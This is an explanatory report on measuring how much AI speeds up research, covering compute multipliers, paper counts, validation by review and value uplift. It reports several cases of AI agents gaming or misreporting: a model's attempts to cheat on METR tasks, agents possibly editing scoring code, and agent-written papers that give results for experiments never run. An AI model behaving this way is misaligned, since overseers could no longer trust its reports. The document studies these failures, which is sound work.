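Selection can also inflate the human result in a comparison. TasteVal's baseline is the best expert attempt on each task, with 24 experts across eight tasks, or an average of three per task. Each model's result is an average over six runs. If people and models were equally good and equally variable, the best of three people would still beat the average run by about 0.85 standard deviations. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 therefore probably understates its lead over a typical expert in the study. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

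### Converting a score into hours

One way to avoid the problem of scale is to estimate how long people would need to reach the same score as the agent. This requires a human curve, H(t), which gives the score people reach after t hours. If the agent scores s, its human-equivalent time is the t at which H(t) = s.

METR's figures for NanoGPT can be used to convert gains roughly into human time. People needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain, so Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain is worth about 24 hours of human work, or $3,600. The agent had up to five days and $10,000, so a score that looked like a modest success compares poorly with human work. However, most of the agent's money went on experiments, and METR thinks a better-designed setup would have cost much less.

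In a separate note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) gives another reason to convert. If an agent's human-equivalent time were stable across tasks, researchers could predict how well it would do on a new task just by knowing how long the task takes people.

An agent's score can't be converted into measured human hours if it is higher than any score on the human curve, as when the best expert finishes at 1.0 and the agent at 1.5. Researchers can guess how the curve would continue, or count only how quickly the agent reached 1.0, which ignores its progress beyond that point. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this problem by comparing the newest models with an older one, Opus 5.0. If a new model needs half as much computing as Opus 5.0 to reach the same score, and Opus 5.0 is 1.1 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier is 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. This multiplier is still nominally relative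 to human experts, but no person has reached the scores at which the two models are compared.

METR's time horizons, which also express AI ability in human hours, have a similar problem at the top of the range. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. The highest figure was beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

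InnovationEval includes only one human result, the published method, and no record of how good the researchers' work was after each week. Sol's 15% of the gain therefore can't be converted into 15% of the researchers' time. They may have spent months without measurable progress before one idea produced most of the improvement, in which case any partial score corresponds to nearly as many hours as full success.

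METR notes that many parts of AI research don't consist of improving a score that already exists, and this is true of a good deal of safety research. To see what happens without a score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts had been able to see their scores. Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 usually built its tests from its own training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly.

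## Volume of output

Much research has no score to improve or agreed standard to reach, but it still produces papers, experiments and code that can be counted. Computers log these automatically, so the counts take almost no effort to collect, continue for years without a gap and don't depend on anyone's memory. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. They could hardly have made the same mistake about how many changes they had merged, because their projects record every one.

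Contaldi (2026) looked for AI's effect on arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, using only submission counts and authors' names. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from 2022 until November 2025, close to the historical rate. Over the next ten months they averaged 17% above that trend. The rise began soon after AI companies released models that could work for long periods with little supervision. Because the data were public, an AI agent could collect them, run the analysis and draft the paper in under four hours. Contaldi estimates the same work would have taken at least a week without the agent.

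A count of finished tasks also includes those that agents complete in parallel. OpenAI reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily users on its staff regularly got more than 60 hours of work a day from its coding agent, Codex, by running many agents at once.

More attempts are also useful in themselves if a quick test can pick out the good ones. If one attempt in twenty works, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and fifty have a 92% chance, but without a quick test somebody has to read all fifty results. Anthropic gives each new model a task that has such a test. The model must make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four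 to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold gain is in the program's speed, not the speed of research, but it shows how much repeated attempts can achieve when a failure uses only computing time.

### What AI companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published counts from their own research teams. The OpenAI figures below come from *Research acceleration* (2026). Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and AI companies charge by the token.

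| Company | Count | Figure in 2026 | Evidence of | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level | Much more code going into use | Whether the code had to be so long, or was worth writing |
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% | Who writes the code | How long people spend directing and reviewing it |
| OpenAI | Tokens per researcher per day | Median over $600, top tenth over $7,000 | Heavy reliance on agents | What the researchers got for the money |
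| OpenAI | Agent working time | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | Agents working more hours than people | What an agent's hour is worth |
| OpenAI | Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since January 2025, when tracking began | More testing of ideas | How much is due to extra chips, and how much the experiments taught anyone |

Tokens and agent hours measure the resources used in research rather than its output. The blogger Willison describes a chart in which OpenAI's median daily spending per researcher rises from about $150 in June to about $600 in late August. This increase doesn't show that research output also quadrupled, since an agent that fails and tries again uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time. OpenAI expects that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics" because the tasks that are hardest to automate will hold it back.

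A total can also stay the same while the work behind it changes. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to them for one kind of training fell by 59%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17%. The total barely changed because the other models had been using far more chips, but researchers had lost much of their access to the newest models.

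Anthropic measures its eightfold rise in code per engineer against two different baselines, 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Code per engineer was flat until 2024 and climbed during 2025, so the second baseline is higher and the two multiples can't both be exactly 8. In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with AI than they would have without it, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about 4 times, half the multiple for code, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

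Counting finished changes instead of lines doesn't solve the problem, because changes vary widely in size. In Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic says he shipped 22 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Each could be a corrected typo or a new feature. Anthropic's report that Claude shipped over 800 fixes in April is more informative only because it adds that the fixes made a class of errors a thousand times rarer.

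### Papers written with language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the effect of AI on individual scientists' output. They collected 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (for social science, law and the humanities). To detect AI writing, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. They counted an author as an AI adopter from the first paper flagged this way, then compared the author's monthly output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI. They excluded the core AI fields from the comparison because these were growing quickly anyway.

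Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to that of other authors. The rise was largest among authors who were probably writing in a second language. On bioRxiv, it was 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This fits the researchers' view that the models of the time helped mostly with writing.

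Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the way the study dates adoption may exaggerate the rise. If the detector flags one abstract in ten at random, it will flag at least one paper in 27% of the months in which an author posts three, but in only 10% of the months with a single paper. The supposed date of adoption therefore tends to fall in a busy month, and output seems to rise even if AI had no effect. Renault and colleagues found a similar rise when they flagged papers at random, flagged neutral keywords, or used only data from before ChatGPT.

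*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) replies that these tests overstate the problem. If AI makes authors more productive, random flags will also tend to fall on the extra papers and seem to reproduce the effect. This is a reasonable defence against the first two tests, but it doesn't explain the rise in the data from before ChatGPT, when there was no such surge in papers. AI probably did raise output, but by less than 36%. The steady growth of 8% a year that Contaldi found outside computer science is compatible with a modest effect. If a fifth of authors had written 36% more, the total would have grown by only 7% over several years, which would be hard to see.

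Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether sophisticated writing is still a sign of good research. They measured writing complexity by word and sentence length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. Elaborate academic prose used to take effort and knowledge of the subject, but a model can now easily produce it even for a weak paper.

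The more recent surge in mathematics papers shows that a speedup measured by volume depends heavily on whether papers are counted in total or per author. Excluding papers also listed under computer science, Contaldi found 8,203 mathematics papers in September 2026, 2.1 times as many as the 3,945 in September 2025. But the number of different authors also rose, from 8,267 to 13,536, so there were only 1.27 times as many papers per author.

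Even the per-person figure of 1.27 may be too low. A mathematician who used to publish once a year and now publishes twice is more likely to appear in any given September, and can't be distinguished from a newcomer in a one-month count. The figure would be 1.27 if all the extra authors were newcomers and close to 2.1 if none were. Contaldi adds that the counts can't be used to determine whether mathematicians are establishing more results.

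### One result, several papers

Output also rises when authors divide one result among several papers or submit it more than once in different words. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, received 28,000 submissions, up from 12,000 the year before. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*, by the conference's organisers (Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), describes pairs of papers that report identical results but attribute them to algorithms with different names. In other pairs, each paper presents a slightly different solution to the same problem as the best and doesn't mention the other paper. Some authors had split a single system across several papers, a practice known as "salami slicing". The organisers rejected 141 papers for such overlaps and think the real number was much higher. They suspect that AI contributed, as it can reword a paper in seconds.

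Paper counts could exclude duplicates, but reworded duplicates take a lot of work to find. Within AAAI-26 alone, 6,061 pairs of papers shared an author and had very similar titles and abstracts. A language model ranked such pairs by how much their full texts overlapped, but the rules required three people to agree before the conference rejected a paper that was not an exact copy. The organisers were able to review only 27 of the pairs by hand.

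### The load on reviewers

Counting an author's papers leaves out the time other people spend on them. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that these generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. Since October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected ones. Total submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

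Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time the moderators have, rather than on how much science is done. That is a serious problem if the extra papers are good. Evidence from the journal *Organization Science* suggests that many are not, at least in its field. Submissions there rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in *More Versus Better* that papers with AI-generated writing accounted for nearly all of the increase. Editors rejected 70% of the papers with mostly AI-written abstracts without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44% of those with little or no AI writing. The journal invited revision and resubmission for 3.2% of the first group and 11.9% of the second.

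The last two figures make the difference look larger than it is. Of the 144 mostly AI-written papers that went to reviewers, 46 had not yet been rejected or invited to revise, presumably because many were recent. Among the papers that had a decision after review, 15% of the mostly AI-written ones and 23% of the others were invited to revise. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer had a significant effect on the decision. Researchers who rely heavily on AI may write weaker papers with or without it, but editors have to read those papers either way.

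More papers mean more work for each reviewer when submissions grow faster than the number of reviewers. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of academic publishing, the load stayed at about two reviews each as the number of researchers grew, because newcomers also reviewed. It rose to 6.6 when researchers kept resubmitting rejected papers. AI that lets each person submit more papers is closer to the resubmission case. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) found that ICLR reviews became shorter and reviewers less confident after 2022, while submissions grew. AI companies have a similar problem with code, and Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck.

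### Weighting by quality

An obvious repair is to give each product a weight for its quality and add up the weights. The speedup is then

(number with AI / number without AI) × (average weight with AI / average weight without AI)

If a group writes 20 papers instead of 10 and the average weight per paper falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the speedup is 2 × 0.6, or 1.2. This works only if a weight of 0.5 means the same thing with and without AI.

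Citations are a common way to weight paper counts, but they take years to accumulate and also rise with volume. If a field publishes twice as many papers with reference lists of the usual length, it produces twice as many citations, even if no paper is any better. Ranking each paper against others from the same year removes this inflation, but it also makes the average rank the same every year, so the field's weighted count depends only on the number of papers.

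Review scores arrive sooner, and the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found suggests that complex AI prose did not fool reviewers in 2024, which supports using their scores. But the result would still be distorted if reviewers scored polished writing even slightly higher. If clearer writing raises the average score from 5 to 5.5, output weighted by score rises by 10% with no change in the research.

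Reviews may also be becoming less independent. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that the overlap between reviewers' criticisms of the same ICLR paper rose from 12% to about 21% in one year. Reviewers might be noticing the same real faults or consulting the same AI models. If they are using the same models, three reviews contain less information than they used to. Authors can also learn to please AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies in which authors could shift reviewers' judgements without improving the evidence.

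Acceptance by a journal or conference is harder to get than a good score, but it depends on how many papers the venue takes. If a conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, twice as many submissions produce twice as many accepted papers, whatever their quality. If it accepts a fixed number, the total can't rise however good the papers become. Resubmitting also helps weak papers, since one with a 20% chance at each conference has a 59% chance of being accepted somewhere in four attempts.

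The companies can weight their counts by how often agents succeed. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If the number of tasks stayed the same, the weighted count would nearly triple over that period. OpenAI also reports rising success rates, but only for tasks whose outcome it could establish, which probably excludes many of the hardest to judge. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge success, and it counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session with a mistake that neither the user nor the model detects therefore counts as a success.

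## Rate of validated findings

In a weighted count, ten papers with a weight of 0.1 add up to as much as one paper with a weight of 1, even though researchers can't build on ten unreliable results the way they can on one sound result. If the purpose of research is to establish what is true and useful, a result should count only once it has passed a check, however many hours went into it.

The rate of validated findings can be measured per researcher-hour or per month. If a group produces V₀ validated findings in H₀ hours without AI, and V₁ in H₁ hours with it, the speedup is

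(V₁ / H₁) / (V₀ / H₀)

The hours include the time people spend on failed attempts and on checking. Suppose a group makes ten attempts in 1,000 hours without AI, and four pass. With AI it makes 30 attempts in 1,000 hours, and six pass. The speedup is 3 by output volume but 1.5 by validated findings. If those 30 attempts had needed only 500 hours of human work but the same number of months, the speedup in validated findings would be 3 per researcher-hour and 1.5 per month.

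### Kinds of validation

"Validated" can mean anything from passing an automatic test to surviving years of use. The checks below run roughly from weak to strong.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | The result meets a criterion fixed in advance | Anything the criterion leaves out |
| Review of the manuscript | A reader finds the argument convincing | Invented numbers, or experiments that nobody ran |
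| Inspection of code and data | The reported numbers come from work that took place | A trivial question or a badly chosen experiment |
| Expert review | Someone who knows the question well thinks the answer sound and new | Errors the expert didn't look for |
| Replication | Other people get the same result | A flaw that both studies share |
| Use by others | The result holds up when further work depends on it | Little, but the evidence can take years to arrive |

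Which kind of validation is strongest depends on the claim. An automatic test is strong evidence that a program runs faster but weak evidence that a discovery matters. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. They left the data, the older methods and the scoring scripts, and asked an agent using GPT-5 to invent its own method. The agent beat the older methods in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the original researchers' method. The scoring script is better evidence of that success than a reader's judgment of a write-up would be, because it runs the method and measures the result. But the script can't show whether the method is new or why it works. Garikaparthi and colleagues also needed a second agent to search the logs for cheating, such as edits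 to the scoring code.

### Shadow evaluations

Open-ended questions have no such script. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with two unpublished papers that Clark described. Its method is called a *shadow evaluation* because the agent shadows a study that people have already done. The agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. They have spent months on the question, and the agent can't find their answer online or remember it from training.

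Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was about how to detect when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the examples it was given. For each question, Kirgis and colleagues initially gave Claude Opus 4.8 five days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for chips, and access to the web. The model worked through OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, and could send its drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for more readable prose.

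The agents completed all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers who wrote the original papers still rejected both of the agents' papers.

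| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring problems in the logs. The agents had poor judgement about how much evidence a good paper needs. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and, when the ideas failed, presented the failures as findings. The agent working on the alarm tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that none could, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

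The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism, mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in any round, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents didn't start over either. The alarm agent had discarded six approaches within 14 hours, but it never changed direction after that, although it had 110 hours left.

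Both agents also managed their resources badly, finishing with more than half of their model credits unspent. Finally, they lost track of instructions. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

To test whether the problem was OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using the same time and model budgets. Sol managed its budget differently but no better, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset with a data shift, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

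The two main runs therefore score very differently depending on the definition. They completed every engineering step and produced two papers, each in six days, but no validated findings. Time to fixed quality cannot be measured for them because neither paper reached the standard. The count of zero validated findings depends on counting whole papers. Someone who counted individual results might credit the agent with one finding, because the reviewer of the personality paper thought one of its results was significant, namely that a model could pick up the style of a misaligned model without giving very misaligned answers.

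The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases could easily get a borderline paper rejected, but they are less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6. The small sample is a bigger problem. Before the experiment, 12 colleagues guessed how likely an agent was to get at least a weak acceptance, and their median guess was 30%. An agent with a 30% chance would still fail twice in a row 49% of the time.

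A shadow evaluation, like METR's expenditure horizon, tests an agent working alone, so it can't measure how much AI speeds up researchers. A researcher who chose the experiments and left the engineering to an agent might still produce validated findings faster than before.

### Reviewing the manuscript or the work behind it

A more lenient judge would have given the agents a better result. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that scores manuscripts, recommended acceptance for some of their early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such a tool misses. In that study, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot's Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, for a total of 117.

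The Stanford tool, which saw only the manuscripts, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to the ICLR conference after weighting accepted and rejected papers by their actual shares. Zhang and colleagues then had all three agents review every paper with access to the code and logs, and also inspected the papers themselves. Claude Code's average fell to 4.60, Codex's from 4.93 to 4.51, and Kimi Code's from 4.24 to 3.38. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09.

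The inspection found that the reported results or settings didn't match the files in 77% of Kimi Code's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's. Some papers gave figures for comparisons that the agent had never run. Codex misreported less often, but 41% of its papers rested on too little evidence, such as a single small dataset. When Codex repeated eight of the areas on much faster chips, its average score fell slightly.

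The number of validated findings in the same 117 papers therefore depends on which check is used. The middle three rows convert each agent's percentages into numbers of papers.

| Check | Papers that pass |
|---|---|
| The agent finished the paper | 117 |
| Results and settings match the code and logs | 73 |
| The Stanford tool's comments amount to acceptance | 23 |
| The Stanford tool gives at least 6 out of 10 | 12 |
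| The paper reaches the standard of a leading conference, judged with the code and logs | 0 |

The whole set cost about $1,000 to produce. A company that relied on the Stanford tool's comments could report 23 validated findings at about $43 each.

The fall in scores is weaker evidence than the mismatches. The second review used different reviewers and instructions, so access to the code may not explain all of the drop. Zhang and colleagues also didn't give the human papers this second review, and some of those would presumably have lost points too. The mismatches come from comparing what a paper reports with what its files contain, which depends much less on opinion.

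The Stanford tool was also poor at distinguishing good human-written papers from bad ones. Human reviewers had scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher on average than rejected ones, but the tool scored them only 0.25 points higher. Its comments implied acceptance for 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

### Two committees for the same paper

Human reviewers are a better check, but they are not very consistent. NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

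| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers are inconsistent in other years too. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from the scores of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025 that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares reviewers' judgements on pairs of papers from 46 conferences and finds that independent reviewers agree 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

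If acceptance is this uncertain, a group's count of validated findings can rise or fall through luck alone. Some accepted papers will also be wrong, which is a separate source of error. But some decisions are more reliable than others. In 2021, committee members marked which of their decisions could have gone the other way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted disagreements over those decisions as agreement, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Review scores had no detectable relation to citations seven years later among accepted papers, but higher scores were associated with more citations among rejected papers. A firm rejection, like the two that the agents received, is therefore better evidence of a paper's quality than a single acceptance.

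Counting only the most celebrated papers would make the measure noisier. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Counting only papers that both committees accept is more promising, but it doubles the reviewing and halves the count, since one committee accepted 206 papers, the other accepted 195, and 99 of these were the same.

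AI reviewers could reduce the disagreement at little cost. *APRES* (2026) finds that different language models agree on papers much more often than the NeurIPS committees did, especially when the same company made the models. But agreement doesn't make them right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers for having long reference lists. The Stanford tool's scores are a reason to test AI reviewers on known good and bad work before trusting them to validate findings.

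### When failure is a finding

A strict count can also miss useful negative results. If a team shows in a week that a promising safety method doesn't work, the result may save other teams months, but a reviewer looking for a new method may reject the paper. NeurIPS (2026) now lets authors submit a paper under the heading "Negative Results", though such papers must meet a high bar for significance and originality.

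A negative result can pass a check like any other. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to take four research ideas from conception to finished paper with AI agents doing almost all the work. The one that succeeded produced a negative result about a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from how much the model's answers vary. The paper showed where the method fails. Three AI reviewers and a human recommended acceptance, and the paper also passed a code audit. The venue was a new conference that required AI systems as first authors, so the check was less demanding than review at NeurIPS.

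The three failed projects did not produce negative results, because a failed attempt counts as a finding only if the experiment was good enough to detect success. In one project, the coding agent ran into time limits while training a complicated system and switched to a simpler design, so Trehan and Chopra learned little about whether the original idea would have worked.

That requirement matters more with AI, because agents can try and discard ideas with very little effort. Zhang and colleagues judged half of the 117 papers underpowered, meaning that their experiments were too limited to support a conclusion. They also found that AI reviewers gave credit for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers would not have counted as a strength. If honestly reporting a failure were enough for a validated finding, a laboratory could raise its count indefinitely by testing bad ideas. The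 rejected paper on the accuracy alarm shows the difference between a supported negative finding and an unsupported one. Its reviewer knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, and agreed with the paper on that point, but the paper wrongly made the much broader claim that no such signal exists.

### Slow checks and small counts

Strong checks take a long time. NeurIPS 2026 scheduled reviewing to start on 29 May and decisions for 24 September, nearly four months later. Replication and use by others can take years, and by then the AI tools under study may be obsolete. Shadow evaluations are faster but take a lot of expert work. Besides the reviews, the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, according to its members' essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

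For historical comparisons, researchers can account for the delay in validation by dating each finding to the month they did the work, rather than the month it passed validation. That doesn't help a safety team with three weeks left before a model's release. The team has to use a faster check and accept that some of its results may later fail a stronger one.

Few findings pass a strong check, so the estimate of the speedup is also imprecise. In the table below, a group produces 1.5 times as many validated findings with AI as without it in the same number of hours. The intervals assume that findings arrive independently at a steady rate.

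| Findings without AI | Findings with AI | Speedup | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.17 to 18 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 1.25 to 1.8 |

If a group has two findings without AI and three with it, the data are compatible with anything from AI making the group almost six times slower to making it 18 times faster. Even 20 findings without AI and 30 with it don't rule out that AI made no difference. Most research groups don't produce 20 strongly validated findings in a year, so they can't measure their own speedup this way, though a field or a large company might be able to.

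One response is to keep the reviewers' grades instead of reducing them to pass or fail. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 give more information than two zeros, and a later model that scored 3 would show progress that a count of acceptances would miss. But this brings back the problem that the steps on a scale may not be equal.

Another option is to apply the strong check to a random sample. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI-assisted results, and experts closely examine 50 of them. If 20 pass, the company can estimate that it has about 400 validated findings, with a 95% interval of roughly 260 to 550. It would need a similar sample of work done without AI to calculate a speedup.

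The sample has to be drawn at random from everything the group finished. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many AI-written papers for review and announce only the acceptances. When the company Sakana AI sent three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a 2025 workshop, reviewers scored one above the acceptance threshold. The number of submissions is public, so anyone can calculate a pass rate of one in three.

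## Value produced rather than time saved

A validated finding may still not be worth the time it took. Suppose a group produces four validated findings in 1,000 hours without AI and eight in the same time with AI, a speedup of 2. If the four extra findings answer minor questions that the group used to skip, and each is worth a fifth as much as one of the original four, the total value rises only from 4 to 4.8, a value uplift of 1.2.

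Adjusting for quality doesn't reveal this, because the extra findings are correct. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes reporting time saved alongside the number of extra errors that reach the people who use the work. This guards against fast but careless work, but both figures describe a fixed set of tasks. A flawless dashboard that nobody needed therefore still counts as hours saved, even though it adds almost nothing to value uplift.

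### Old tasks and new tasks

In May 2026 METR explained why time saved and value can differ so much. AI speeds up some tasks more than others, so people change which tasks they do, and the time saved then depends on which set of tasks someone measures. METR calls the tasks a person would do in a typical day without AI the *old tasks*. The *new tasks* are those the same person chooses when AI is available, whether or not they use it for each one.

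*Uplift on old tasks* is the time the old tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the new tasks. *Uplift in value* compares the value of a day's work with AI to the value of a day's work without it, using the tasks the person would choose in each case.

In METR's example, an engineer spends eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests, which take an hour each without AI, and finishes four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each, so now writes four documents and eight pull requests. The old tasks took eight hours and would take six with AI, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50%.

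METR assumes that a day's value is √(documents × pull requests), which rewards doing some of both. Value then rises 41%, from 4 to 5.7. The three figures differ much more if a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Day without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
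| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

In the second case, two careful studies of the same engineer could report speedups of 1.67 and 3 without either making a mistake.

A study can also mix the two lists by accident. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They weighted categories of work by their importance before AI, which is an old list. But they applied an 80% time saving to each category, and that figure came from the requests people chose to send to Claude. Someone may translate a paragraph five times as fast with Claude, but many of the paragraphs may be ones they wouldn't have translated before, and the speedup on the translations they always did may be smaller.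 METR therefore thinks the 17% is probably too high, although an old list would normally make it too low. METR suspects that its own developer trials also timed a mixture of the two lists, because developers chose their tasks without knowing whether they could use AI.

### Why value lies between the two

In the first example, the old tasks take six hours with AI. In eight hours the engineer could therefore do a third more of everything, or 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, which would be worth a third more than before. The engineer would choose a different mix of tasks only if it were worth at least as much, so value uplift can't be lower than uplift on old tasks.

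Without AI, the new tasks would take 12 hours, so in an eight-hour day the engineer could do two thirds of them, for two thirds of the value. The engineer could have spent the day this way before AI but chose to write four of each instead, so the old day must have been worth at least two thirds of the new one. The new day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old one, and this upper limit equals the uplift on new tasks.

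Economists know this result from measuring the cost of living, where money corresponds to hours and a price cut corresponds to AI. When prices change, statisticians can measure the change using the basket of goods people used to buy (a Laspeyres index) or the one they buy now (a Paasche index). In 1924 Konüs showed that, under certain conditions, the true change in the cost of staying equally well off lies between the two indexes.

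One condition is that doing a third more of every task produces a third more value. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's argument, write this as u(αx) = αu(x), where x is the list of tasks and u its value. Research can easily fail this condition. Suppose a safety team does nothing but test models for dangerous behaviour, and AI lets it run four times as many tests, so uplift on old and new tasks is 4. If many of the extra tests find faults the team already knew about, it may find only twice as many distinct faults.

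Cunningham and Whitfill also define value uplift in hours, as the time needed to produce work of a given value without AI divided by the time needed with it. By this definition the team's value uplift is 4, because it would need four times as long to find the same faults without AI. The figure of 4 is useful for estimating how long the team will take to find a given number of faults, while the figure of 2 is useful for estimating how many it will find in a month.

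### When the order fails

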